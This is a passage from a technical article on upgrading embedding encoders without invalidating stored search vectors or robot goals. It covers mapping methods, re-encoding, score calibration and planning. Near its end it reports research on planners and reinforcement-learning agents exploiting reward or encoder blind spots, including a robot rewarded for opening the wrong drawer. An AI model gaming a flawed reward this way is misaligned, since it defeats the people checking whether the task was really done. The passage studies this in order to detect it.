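Comparing g(new(x)) with old(x) on held-out pairs shows how close a real map comes to this ideal, which the usual search scores don't. Of the different-encoder pairs that Zhao and colleagues tested, bge-base and e5-base aligned most closely. Even after the best rotation, the typical distance between a mapped vector and the old one was 56% of the old vector's length. For vectors of length 1, that means an average cosine of about 0.84. A robot that counts its goal as reached within a distance of 0.3 couldn't rely on a map with a typical error of 0.56.

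### Keeping more of the new model

For search, the aim is to keep the new encoder's improvements while still finding things among the old vectors. One way is to combine the old query vector with the mapped new one. Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026), in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, move along the shortest arc between the two on the unit sphere:

q = [sin((1 − α)θ)·u + sin(αθ)·v] / sin θ.

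Here u is the old query, v is the rotated new query, θ is the angle between them, and α sets how far to move. If u and v are 40 degrees apart and α is 0.25, the combined query lies 10 degrees from the old one. Across several CLIP and SigLIP upgrades, the rotation alone often failed to match the old system, while the combination usually succeeded. The combination requires running both encoders on every query. For a stored objective, α also lets the owner directly control how far each vector departs from the old encoder's output.

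Byun (2026), in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, trains a small network, MKP-Adapter, that needs only the new encoder at search time. Its loss starts with the usual squared distance to the old vectors and adds three terms that preserve the new encoder's structure:

- A second network must be able to reconstruct the original new vector from the mapped one.
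- Distances between pairs of mapped vectors should match those between the original new vectors.
- Angles within triplets of vectors should also stay the same.

Training gives extra weight to the examples that the network preserves worst. The tests covered upgrades from CLIP and E5-V to GME and UniME, two encoders built from large models that handle both images and text. The scores are the percentage of searches whose top result was correct, averaged over three image-and-caption collections.

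| Upgrade | Query | Old system | Plain map | MKP-Adapter | Full backfill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP to GME | Image | 69.80 | 68.63 | 74.13 | 83.20 |
| CLIP to GME | Text | 52.47 | 50.22 | 61.85 | 75.61 |
| CLIP to UniME | Image | 69.80 | 63.35 | 77.76 | 86.52 |
| CLIP to UniME | Text | 52.47 | 56.39 | 63.07 | 77.15 |
| E5-V to UniME | Image | 78.08 | 72.93 | 82.03 | 86.52 |
| E5-V to UniME | Text | 72.41 | 72.11 | 75.27 | 77.15 |

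The plain map, trained only on squared distance, performed worse than the old system in five of the six cases. MKP-Adapter outperformed the old system in all six and achieved 32–60% of the improvement available from a full backfill.

To check that the extra terms worked, Byun also mapped the new encoder's gallery vectors, so that both queries and gallery used mapped vectors. For image queries in the E5-V upgrade, MKP-Adapter scored 86.30, almost the same as the unmapped new encoder. The plain map scored 76.88, below even the old encoder, so it had discarded much of what made the new encoder better.

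This training takes more data than you would expect from Drift-Adapter's figures. With 5,000 examples, the E5-V upgrade scored below the old system, and results did not level off until about 200,000. MKP-Adapter is also less suitable for an owner who wants to keep the old judgements, because its extra terms pull the mapped vectors away from the old ones wherever the two encoders disagree.

### Converting the stored vectors instead

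A forward map F converts old vectors into the new space. The operator applies it once to the whole gallery, and new queries then need no conversion. If the map is a rotation Q, converting in either direction gives the same distances, since ‖Qx − g‖ = ‖x − Qᵀg‖ for any new embedding x and stored goal g. With other maps, the direction matters. A forward map converts the goal once, so any error is a fixed displacement of the goal. A backward map converts every state the agent considers, and its error can vary between states.

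Ramanujan and colleagues' forward-compatible training fits F by minimising the squared distance between F(old(x)) and new(x). It can also use side information, which they propose saving with each old vector. A later method, FastFill, adds a loss from the new model's classifier and estimates how uncertain each conversion is, so the operator can re-encode the least certain items first.

Ricci and colleagues compared these methods on two ImageNet upgrades. Their own method trains a forward map and a backward rotation together, so that converted old vectors align with rotated new ones. The scores are the percentage of queries whose top result is correct.

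| Query and gallery | 500 to 1,000 classes | ResNet-18 to ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 43.56 | 55.62 |
| Rotated new queries, old gallery | 43.94 | 65.54 |
| New queries, gallery converted by forward-compatible training | 57.21 | 72.54 |
| New queries, gallery converted by FastFill | 57.21 | 73.33 |
| Rotated new queries, gallery converted by Ricci and colleagues' map | 57.41 | 73.53 |
| New encoder, full backfill | 61.61 | 76.62 |

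In the first upgrade, the forward maps achieved about three quarters of the available improvement, while the rotation achieved almost none. The old encoder was trained without half the classes, yet its vectors evidently contained enough information to tell many of them apart. The forward map made good use of this information, which ordinary distances in the old space captured poorly.

For text, *Embedding-Converter* (Yoon and Arık, 2025) trains a four-layer network to match both the target vectors and the distances between them. Converting document vectors from one version of Google's Gecko encoder to the next raised the average search score on 13 collections from 0.5067 to 0.5362, compared with 0.5609 for full re-encoding. Converting from an OpenAI encoder to the newer Gecko raised it from 0.5209 to 0.5314.

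The OpenAI conversion lowered the score on six of the 13 collections, which the averages don't show, although on four of those six the newer Gecko scored lower than the OpenAI encoder. The training data also included passages from these 13 collections. On 12 collections that weren't in the training data, both conversions improved every score and achieved about 50% and 28% of the possible gain.

Converting stored embeddings is far cheaper than re-encoding the documents. For a billion documents of 256 tokens each, Yoon and Arık estimate that converting to Gecko takes 15 hours and $75, while re-encoding takes 2,222 hours and $20,480. They describe the savings as roughly a hundredfold, but in their cost figures for three encoders, conversion is from about 22 to 273 times cheaper.

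### Between a rotation and a free linear map

Ricci and colleagues propose a compromise called λ-orthogonality, which allows some stretching but penalises too much of it. They train a linear map with weight matrix W and add the penalty

σ(α(‖WWᵀ − I‖ − λ)) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖.

The norm ‖WWᵀ − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of WWᵀ − I. It is zero when W is a rotation and grows as W moves further from being a rotation. The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the penalty is strong when the norm exceeds λ and fades when the norm is smaller. α sets how sharply the penalty changes between the two.

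Adapting the upgrade from ResNet-18 to ViT-L for bird photographs, with λ = 12, raised accuracy on the old gallery from 44.82 to 60.64. On a fully backfilled gallery, the mapped encoder scored 75.44, compared with 71.78 without the map. A rotation couldn't have improved the backfilled score, because it leaves distances between new vectors unchanged. But the training also used class labels, so the map was fitted partly to the bird classes as well as to translating between encoders.

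The penalty limits only the total distortion, so most of it could fall in one direction. If a departure of 12 were spread evenly over the 1,024 dimensions of ViT-L's vectors, each would stretch by about 17%. If it were all in one direction, that direction could stretch by a factor of 3.6. Stretching one direction this much might hardly affect an average search score, but it could change which states count as close to a particular goal. Anyone using such a map for a stored goal should check the singular values of W, which give the amount of stretching in each direction.

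### Translating without pairs

If the old encoder is gone and no originals survive, the operator has no pairs of old and new vectors for the same items. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which learns from unpaired collections of old and new vectors. Small networks convert both sets into a shared space, through which vec2vec can translate vectors from one encoder to the other.

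In one test on texts from Natural Questions, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the true ones. In batches of 8,192 candidates, the closest vector was the right one 99% of the time. Without translation, the right vector ranked about 4,169th on average, roughly what random guessing would produce.

The same test shows why average cosine is a poor measure of success. Another method, which matches the two collections by optimal transport, reached an average cosine of 0.70 but almost never ranked the right vector first, and the right vector's average rank was 2,774. Text encoders often place all their vectors in a fairly narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine.

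Vec2vec could help someone who has only a large gallery of old vectors, but not someone whose only surviving old vector is a single goal, because it needs a collection to learn from. Without pairs, nobody can check directly whether a goal was translated correctly, so even an operator who doesn't need pairs for training should keep a few old vectors with their sources.

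## Re-encoding from source or keeping the old encoder

An operator who still has the original photographs and texts can embed them again with the new encoder instead of translating the stored vectors. An operator who still has the old encoder can keep running it alongside the new one and leave the stored vectors unchanged. Both options avoid the errors of a learned map. They often take too many computing resources for a large gallery, but may be practical for an agent's goals, which are usually far fewer than a search engine's documents.

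### The cost for a gallery and for a few hundred goals

Yoon and Arık estimate that re-encoding a billion documents would take 2,222 hours, or about 125 documents per second. LLM Gateway's *Gemini Embedding 2* lists Google's currently recommended embedding model at $0.20 per million tokens. The table applies both figures to a billion documents and to 500 stored goals, at 256 tokens per item.

| | Gallery | Stored goals |
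|---|---|---|
| Items | 1 billion | 500 |
| Tokens | 256 billion | 128,000 |
| Price | $51,200 | about 3 cents |
| Time | 93 days | 4 seconds |

The burden of re-encoding, which led engineers to develop compatible training, is therefore almost absent for goals. The other drawbacks of a rebuild are smaller too. Zhao and colleagues point out that keeping an old index doubles storage and the work of every write, since each new document needs an entry in both indexes. Users also get the old model's results until the switch, and in the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, those results had 0.047 lower recall. But a second copy of 500 goals, at 768 numbers each, takes about 1.5 megabytes, and the wait is a few seconds.

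A gallery operator can spread the work out by encoding documents only when a search needs them, as window re-ranking does. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how much encoding this takes. If each query re-ranks K of the N documents, the expected share encoded after m queries is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)^m.

With 50 candidates per query, a million passages and about 7,000 queries, at most 29.5% of the passages are encoded. The measured share was 25.4–26.5%, because some passages come up in many searches but are encoded only once. The operator must still encode the rest before retiring the old index.

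The cost comparison applies to an agent's goals, but not to everything it stores. Software like Neo4j's also saves messages, facts and reasoning steps, and a busy agent could accumulate millions of them.

Most of the work in re-encoding goals is probably checking the results. If a person spends five minutes on each of 500 goals, the review takes about 42 hours. A learned map wouldn't shorten the review, since its output needs at least as much checking.

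### How to re-encode a goal

Neo4j publishes a procedure for re-encoding an agent's memory. Adapted to stored goals, it looks like this:

1. Pause the agent and back up its goals, together with the name and settings of the encoder that produced them.
2. Run the new encoder on every source record. List any goal without a source record separately, so that nobody counts it as done.
3. Check the number and length of the new vectors, then test the agent on saved cases, including old ones.
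4. Switch the encoder, the goals and their thresholds at the same time.
5. If a test fails, restore the backup and the old encoder's settings together.

Returning to the old encoder by restoring only the settings is dangerous if the new encoder has already replaced some of the stored vectors, because the old encoder's outputs would then be compared with vectors from both encoders. Each stored vector should also carry a label naming its encoder, since vectors from different encoders can have the same number of dimensions.

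The source record has to be the exact input the encoder received. Neo4j's software, for example, embeds a user's preference as its category, a colon, the preference, and then any context in brackets. Someone who re-encodes only the preference will get a different vector, even with the same encoder.

Images have a similar problem because each encoder has its own way of preparing them. In the upgrade from CLIP to Qwen that Wang and colleagues tested, the old encoder shrank each photograph and cropped it to a central square, while the new one resized the whole photograph without cropping. If a photograph was a third wider than it was tall, the crop removed a quarter of the picture. An open door at the edge would not have affected the old goal but could affect the new one. The owner could avoid this by also saving the cropped version.

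### When re-encoding is impossible or not enough

The simplest obstacle to re-encoding is a deleted source. A company might delete photographs of customers' homes for privacy reasons and keep only the vectors. Neo4j advises recovering missing text before claiming that the new system retrieves equally well, because rebuilding an index can't recreate the text. If recovery is impossible, the operator needs the old encoder, a learned map or a description through anchors.

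Some stored goals were computed rather than encoded from a single observation. An engineer might have averaged the embeddings of twenty photographs of tidy kitchens so that no single kitchen's furniture counted too much. The average is easy to recompute with the new encoder if all twenty photographs survive and somebody recorded the method. Re-encoding is harder if the engineer adjusted the vector step by step until the robot behaved well, because the result may not match any possible photograph. The engineer could run the same optimisation with the new encoder, but this requires the original test cases and could produce a robot that behaves differently in other situations.

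Re-encoding may also fail to preserve what people approved. Suppose the household robot's owner watched it for a week, adjusted its threshold and was satisfied with where it stopped. The owner approved the behaviour that the old vector produced. Embedding the original photograph again gives a correct new vector, but nobody has approved the behaviour that vector produces.

The remedy is to save examples of the approved behaviour along with the photograph. Suppose the owner accepted three stopping places and rejected two, and the new encoder gives these distances from the goal:

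| Saved view | Owner's decision | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| By the sink | accept | 0.08 |
| By the table | accept | 0.12 |
| By the window | accept | 0.18 |
| Doorway | reject | 0.25 |
| Hallway | reject | 0.60 |

The old threshold of 0.3 would now accept the doorway, but any threshold between 0.18 and 0.25 reproduces all five decisions. If the new encoder had placed the doorway at 0.15, no threshold would have worked, and the owner would have needed a different goal vector. Five examples can reveal a bad update before the robot moves, but they are too few to show that the robot will behave well elsewhere.

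### Keeping the old encoder as the measuring instrument

The operator can keep the existing goal vector and freeze the old encoder, using it only to measure progress towards the goal. The agent uses the new encoder for everything else. Every saved distance and threshold then keeps its meaning, at least for the same input prepared in the same way. This works even if the source is gone or the goal was never an observation.

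Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured what happens when the encoder behind a reward changes. The experiment trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to write answers that earn high scores from a reward model. Chu added a second reward from a small network, a technique called reward shaping:

total reward = reward model's score + 0.3 · Φ(prompt embedding, response embedding).

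The network Φ learned beforehand, on 64 auxiliary tasks, to score good responses higher than bad ones. It stayed fixed while the language model trained. The embeddings came from one of the last layers of a language model. Chu compared using a frozen copy of the model from before this training with using the model in training, whose embeddings changed as it learned.

| Source of embeddings | Variance of Φ over 1,000 steps | Win rate |
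|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.002 | 90.8% |
| Model in training | 0.087 | 87.1% |
| No shaping reward | – | 84.3% |

The win rate, corrected for answer length, is from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4-Turbo compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. Shaping raised it by 6.5 points with the frozen copy but only 2.8 with the changing embeddings, so changing the encoder removed more than half the benefit.

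The variances are harder to interpret. A frozen encoder always gives the same embedding for the same input, so Φ should not vary on fixed inputs. The variance of 0.002 must have another cause, perhaps that the model's responses changed during training. Some of the 0.087 could have the same cause, so the 43-fold difference does not measure representation drift alone.

The change in the experiment was also milder than most updates, because the model in training started as an exact copy of the frozen one and drifted away from it within a single training run. An independently trained encoder would probably make Φ's scores meaningless. Chu tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The frozen copy required no extra memory because this form of training already uses one to stop the model from changing too much, but an operator who keeps an old encoder after an update usually needs extra memory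 for it.

One drawback of keeping the old encoder is that it has to process every observation that the agent compares with a stored goal. This may add little computation for a robot that checks its progress once a second, but a lot for an agent that scores thousands of possible outcomes. Some agents also predict those outcomes as vectors in the new encoder's space, which the old encoder can't process.

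Customers of a commercial service can't always keep the old encoder. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced a Google model that embeds text, images, video and audio, and succeeds a text-only model. If Google withdraws the older model, customers will still have their stored vectors but won't be able to embed new observations to compare with them. They should embed a sample of their data with both models while both are available, even if they don't yet plan to fit a map between them.

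Keeping the old encoder also keeps its weaknesses. If it learned from pictures of separate rooms, it may give an open-plan kitchen an embedding close to the living room's, and a robot that relies on it won't recognise its goal after the owner knocks down a wall. Chu notes that a model trained on a fixed reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's blind spots, and freezing an encoder preserves its blind spots too. A more capable agent may also be better at finding situations that the old encoder wrongly scores as successes. Running both encoders and asking a person to review the cases where they disagree would catch some of these errors.

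### When old and new vectors share a gallery

A large gallery contains both old and new vectors during a backfill, which Seo and colleagues say can take months. They search the old and new vectors separately and merge the results by distance. At first this required running both encoders on every query, so they added a learned map that produces the old-space query from the new one. In their tests, accuracy rose steadily as the backfill progressed, even without adjusting the scores.

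Byun and colleagues found that this success depended on easy conditions. The old and new encoders gave similar ranges of scores, and each query had 49 to 99 correct images, usually spread over both parts of the gallery, so favouring the wrong part did little harm. With the same models, accuracy fell sharply at the start of the backfill when they re-encoded whole classes at a time, which kept all the correct images for a query in the same part.

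They then used images to search for captions in an upgrade from CLIP to GME, one of the two upgrades in which every new best-match score exceeded every old one. Merging by raw score therefore always put a re-encoded caption first, however well a caption with its old vector matched.

Wang and colleagues' version of BT² for images and text reached 61.27% on the old CLIP gallery and 72.32% after a full backfill, but only 13.81% with 10% of the gallery re-encoded. Adjusting the scores raised that last figure to 61.42%, which shows that the embeddings did not cause the drop.

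### Matching the top scores

PoTAS, the method that Byun and colleagues propose, converts new scores to the old scale with

corrected score = a · new score + b.

It can't fit a and b from pairs of scores, since each gallery item has only one vector. Instead it compares the highest scores from each part, which are the ones that decide the merge:

a = SD(top old scores) / SD(top new scores)

b = mean(top old scores) − a · mean(top new scores)

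SD is the standard deviation, and it and the mean are calculated from all the queries served so far. Suppose the top old scores have a mean of 0.26 and an SD of 0.03, and the top new scores have a mean of 0.62 and an SD of 0.06. Then a = 0.5 and b = 0.26 − 0.31 = −0.05. If a query's best old match scores 0.33 and its best new match scores 0.68, merging by raw score picks the new match. PoTAS corrects the new score to 0.5 × 0.68 − 0.05 = 0.29, which is below 0.33, so it picks the old match.

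By default, PoTAS takes 20 top scores in total, split between the old and new parts of the gallery in proportion to their sizes. When 10% of the gallery is new, it takes 2 from the new part and 18 from the old. A larger part tends to have higher top scores because it contains more items, and it is also more likely to contain the right answer. Taking 20 scores from each part would hide this advantage, because the top 20 make up a much larger share of a small part.

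PoTAS also adjusts b for each query, weighting the query's own top scores by three quarters and the pooled ones by one quarter. In the example, suppose this query's own top scores average 0.27 in the old part and 0.60 in the new. These averages alone give b = −0.03, and including the pooled scores makes it −0.035. The corrected new score is then 0.305, so the old match still ranks higher.

Byun and colleagues averaged accuracy over the whole backfill for four upgrades. With MKP-Adapter supplying the old-space queries, accuracy was 61.8% when merging by raw score, 67.6% when standardising each part's scores separately, and 71.0% when matching the top scores. Training the adapter further on the most misleading wrong answers raised the last figure to 72.7%. Only the full method did better than the old system, on average, from the start of the backfill. It still helped when popular items or whole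 clusters moved first, although the size rule assumes a random order. Raw scores worked slightly better in one test, where the old encoder was already good at matching long captions.

Wang and colleagues use labelled examples instead. For each encoder version, they fit a function that converts a similarity score into an estimated probability that the item is relevant. The function never decreases as the score rises, so it keeps the order of items within each version and changes only comparisons between versions. This calibration improved average accuracy during re-encoding in 33 of 39 combinations of method and upgrade. The largest gain was 25 points, and the largest loss in the other six was 1.2 points.

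The labels need to resemble the searches the system will handle. When Byun and colleagues fitted the same kind of function on a separate collection of captions, average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 63.4%. Matching the top scores used no labels and reached 68.5%.

### Agents with goals on different scales

An agent that weighs several goals has the same problem if some of its scores come from the old encoder and some from the new. Suppose the household robot chooses a plan by adding up its scores for two goals, a clear table and a closed window. Its owner gave the goals equal weight when both used the old encoder, but the window goal alone now uses the new encoder. The correction from the previous example (a = 0.5, b = −0.05) would recover the window goal's old scores.

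| Plan | Table, old scale | Window, new scale | Raw total | Window, corrected | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.245 | 0.565 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.290 | 0.550 |

The robot used to choose plan A and now chooses plan B, although neither its goals nor their official weights have changed. The new scores vary twice as much, so the window counts twice as heavily. The constant b doesn't affect this choice, because it adds the same amount to both plans, but it would matter for a robot that always works on the goal with the lowest score. Old scores are consistently lower, so that robot would keep returning to the table even when the table was nearly clear and the window was wide open.

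PoTAS's way of finding a and b isn't suitable for this because it assumes that the best matches in the two parts of the gallery are about equally good, once the sizes of the parts are taken into account. Two goals can differ greatly in how close they are to completion, and forcing their scores to have the same average would erase that difference. The owner can instead score the same saved states against the same goal with both encoders, which isn't possible in a half-migrated gallery. Those pairs of scores show directly how the window's new scores relate to its old ones. The relation may differ between goals, so each goal needs its own fit, tested on states not used to fit it.

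With only a few hundred goals, it is simpler to re-encode them all and switch at once, which avoids mixing versions. The owner should still test the trade-offs between goals, since the new encoder may spread the scores of some more than others. If one goal has lost its source, the owner can keep the old encoder for all the goals until someone defines a replacement. This preserves the old trade-offs but delays any improvement the new encoder would bring in judging the other goals.

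## Stored goals in agents that plan

An agent that plans compares its stored goal with thousands of possible futures, rather than with an existing gallery as a search engine does. It then tries to bring about the future that scores best. Many of these agents use a latent world model, a network that predicts how the embedding of the camera's view will change if the agent takes a given action. The model doesn't have to generate an image of the predicted view, so the agent can try out many plans quickly.

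### How the agent uses its goal

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a typical planner for a robot arm. The goal is a photograph of the finished job, and the robot works towards it like this:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal embedding z_g and the camera's current view into an embedding z.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of T actions.
3. For each sequence, a predictor P works out the embedding that would follow the first action, uses that prediction to work out the next, and continues to the end.
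4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, which is the distance between its predicted end and the goal.
5. It keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times. Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, then takes a new picture and plans again.

The cost in step 4 is

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z, s) − z_g‖₁,

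where s is the position of the robot's hand and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use the squared Euclidean distance instead.

A stored goal of this kind can be much larger than an embedding in an image gallery. The V-JEPA 2 encoder represents each view as a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, 360,448 in total. The planner's cost function compares the predicted grid with the goal grid patch by patch. If a new encoder divides the picture into a different grid, a map that converts one patch at a time can't translate the goal, because the old and new patches cover different parts of the picture.

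### What happens when the encoder is replaced

These systems all freeze the encoder. The V-JEPA 2 team trained its encoder on videos, then kept it fixed while training the predictor on about 62 hours of robot recordings. DINO-WM uses a ready-made image encoder and never changes it. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, the encoder and the predictor both stay fixed once the robot starts work. A goal vector therefore stays valid until someone replaces the encoder.

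Replacing the encoder also means training a new predictor, since the old one takes in and produces old embeddings. Every future the new predictor imagines is a vector in the new space. The old encoder can't convert these futures into old embeddings for comparison with an old goal, because it needs a picture and an imagined future has none.

If the goal's photograph survives, re-encoding it solves this problem. Otherwise, the engineers have four options:

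| Option | What the agent runs for each imagined future | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the goal with a forward map | Nothing extra | The goal may land in the wrong place |
| Convert each future with a backward map | The map | The error differs from one future to the next |
| Decode each future into a picture | A decoder and the old encoder | Slow, and the pictures are imperfect |
| Plan with the old encoder and old predictor | The old predictor | No benefit from the new model |

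Decoders for these models exist, but engineers usually build them to produce images for people to look at. DINO-WM's decoder is optional, and planning doesn't use it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains a small decoder on frozen embeddings to check what they contain, since this type of world model doesn't generate images. A person can recognise a kitchen in a blurred picture, but the blur may change the old encoder's embedding more than switching from one plan to another would. Decoding also takes a lot of compute when a single search considers 9,000 plans, as in some of the experiments below.

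The old encoder can still process real pictures, so an agent could plan with a converted goal and use the old encoder, with its original goal and threshold, only to decide when to stop. If the conversion were slightly wrong, the agent might wander near its goal without finishing, but it wouldn't report success in a place that the old encoder rejects.

### Stable subgoals in hierarchical agents

The experiments closest to an encoder update come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In some of these experiments, the encoder keeps training while the agent uses it to set goals.

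*Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents HESS, an agent with two policies, which are networks that choose what to do. Every 50 steps, the high-level policy picks a subgoal g, which is a point in the embedding space. The low-level policy moves the robot and earns a reward of −‖φ(s) − g‖, where φ(s) is the embedding of the current state. If training moves the embeddings, the same point g stands for a different place, and the high-level policy's experience of which subgoals work goes out of date.

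The main loss for the encoder is

‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖ + max(0, δ − ‖φ(s_t) − φ(s_{t+c})‖).

It pulls consecutive states together and pushes states c steps apart until the distance between them reaches δ. HESS adds a stability term,

L_s = average over stored states of λ(s) · ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖,

where φ_old is the encoder just before the current update. The weight λ(s) is a positive constant for the 30% of states with the lowest main loss and zero for the rest. Embeddings that already satisfy the main loss therefore tend to stay where they are, while poorly fitted ones, often from places the robot has only just discovered, can move freely.

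Li and colleagues tested HESS on simulated robots. A four-legged "ant" had to find its way through mazes or push a block aside, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to clear a hurdle or climb a hill. The robot received a reward of 1 for getting within 1.5 units of a distant target and nothing otherwise. In some versions, a 5-by-5-pixel image from above replaced the robot's coordinates. HESS did better than all five competing methods on every task.

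Removing the stability term lowered success most clearly in the image-based tasks. It made less difference when the robot's coordinates were provided, probably because the encoder's task was then easier. In plots of the embeddings from one image-based maze, those near the start hardly moved after 250,000 steps with the term, but all of them kept moving without it. As a result, the best subgoal from the same starting position lay upwards in the embedding space at 250,000 steps and to the right at 650,000.

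### Why anchoring worked here

The stability term resembles the squared-distance penalty that failed in Shen and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, but HESS anchors only some of the states, so the penalty rarely conflicts with the main loss. This may not be the main reason it worked, since learning became only slightly less efficient when Li and colleagues anchored a larger share of the states.

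The starting point probably matters more. HESS continues to train the same network, so φ equals φ_old and the penalty is zero at the start of each update. The penalty only has to keep embeddings where they already are, whereas a new face encoder must first be trained to map inputs to the old positions. HESS also trains every version with the same loss, and its embedding space has few dimensions.

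Shen and colleagues compared new vectors directly with old ones, whereas Li and colleagues measured whether the robot reached its target. The robot's policies kept learning throughout, so they could adapt to small changes in the embeddings. Li and colleagues did not test whether the robot could reach a subgoal saved 500,000 steps earlier. It might have failed, because each update anchors the encoder only to the previous version, and small changes can add up.

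Anyone who controls an encoder's training could still use the idea by continuing from the old weights and anchoring the states around each stored goal. But the rule for selecting states would need to change, because a low training loss shows that a state's embedding suits the encoder's own objective, while the owner wants to preserve the states whose old scores people have approved.

*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later found that HESS's embeddings can still drift. The paper made the maze tasks harder by adding random noise to the robot's position and varying the start and target. In one of these tasks, the HESS embeddings kept changing dramatically and many of its subgoals were unreachable. The paper's method replaces the fixed embedding of each state with a probability distribution, using a Gaussian process,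 a statistical model that gives similar states similar values. Its embedding space did not change significantly after 5 million steps, and its advantage over HESS grew with the amount of noise. The trained encoder and low-level policy also gave the robot a head start on a different task. But the method keeps embeddings stable only within one training process, and doesn't help with a separately trained encoder.

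A simpler solution is to store the goal as a picture. In *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025), the encoder also keeps training, but every 5,000 steps the system re-encodes the goal picture and recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience.

### How planning exploits errors

A learned map usually has small errors for most inputs and larger ones for a few. In image search, a large error spoils the occasional query. A planner is more vulnerable because it searches for the future that appears closest to the goal, so it may choose one that appears closer than it is because of an error.

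As with similarity scores, a limit on the map's error also limits how much a state's distance from a stored goal g can change. If a backward map places the state at m, never more than ε from its old embedding o, then

| ‖m − g‖ − ‖o − g‖ | ≤ ‖m − o‖ ≤ ε.

However hard the planner searches, the state it chooses can be at most 2ε further from the goal than the best available state, because the map can make the chosen state look up to ε closer than it is and the best state up to ε further away.

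A low average error doesn't guarantee a uniform bound. If a map has an error of 0.01 on 999 states and 0.5 on one, its average error is only about 0.0105. But if the large error makes that one state look closer to the goal, the planner may choose it every time. Testing more held-out pairs doesn't give a uniform bound either, because errors outside the sample may be larger than any in it.

Random errors also become a problem when the planner has many candidates. Suppose each candidate's measured distance has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The table gives the expected size of the largest underestimate among the candidates.

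| Candidates | Most favourable error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 |

Suppose the household robot counts its goal as reached within a distance of 0.3, and all 1,000 of its candidate plans actually end 0.45 away. The best of them will appear to end about 0.29 away, so the robot will wrongly accept it. If the true distances also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors, the planner partly selects for plans that are actually better, and the chosen plan's error averages about 0.11 instead of 0.16.

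In practice, unlike in this example, similar states tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 candidates are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent draws. But the cross-entropy method draws its later candidates near the best earlier ones, which can move the search step by step towards the largest error.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on how bad the chosen plan can be. The limit depends on the predictor's largest error over all the candidate plans, not its average error, and on how well embedding distances to the goal correlate with true distances. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the imperfect correlation alone allows the chosen plan's squared distance from the goal to exceed the best plan's by about 3.5 standard deviations. Actual plans may be much better, but a high correlation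 is a weak guarantee when there are many candidates.

A forward map is safer in this respect because it displaces the goal once and leaves the planner no other errors to search through. If the converted goal lies within 0.05 of the correct position, no distance to the goal is wrong by more than 0.05. But nobody can measure the displacement without the goal's source.

### Longer searches can give worse plans

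*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows this kind of exploitation, though the errors came from the world models' predictions and not from a replaced encoder. In one test, DINO-WM had to guide an agent through a door in a wall. Each round of the search considered 300 plans, and the researchers carried out the current best plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling over those 30 rounds. After 60 rounds, success was down to 28%.

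In part of the training data, the stored positions moved only half as far as the agent did in the pictures, so the model underestimated the effect of an action. Its score on ordinary validation data was normal, but the error led the planner to choose actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the data and trained the model further, the success rate rose to 82%.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or less, so exploitation isn't inevitable.

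Tian and colleagues found that the predicted distance couldn't be used to tell which plans would fail. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores better than a randomly chosen failure. On the wall task, the predicted distance had an AUROC of 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Their remedy is a small network that takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions between them. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the estimates. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%.

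This check wouldn't catch errors in a map between encoders, because it compares actions with predictions in the new space, and the planner applies the map afterwards, when it measures the distance to an old goal. Planning again after each action wouldn't necessarily help either. A new picture corrects a bad prediction, because the next plan starts from where the robot really is. But if the map places the pantry too close to the kitchen, it will do so for real pictures of the pantry as well as predicted ones. A robot sent to the kitchen will then arrive in the pantry, measure a short distance to its goal and stop.

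### A visual reward that passes the usual checks

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot trains against a reward computed from pictures. They told it to open the middle drawer of several and used Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, to score its attempts. For comparison, they trained it with a simulator that could detect whether the correct drawer was open.

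| Outcome | Before training | Change with Robometer | Change with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Opens the wrong drawer instead | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

An engineer would probably have approved the Robometer reward. Success rose during training, and the AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850. But for separating successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

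overall AUROC = λ · (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC against other failures),

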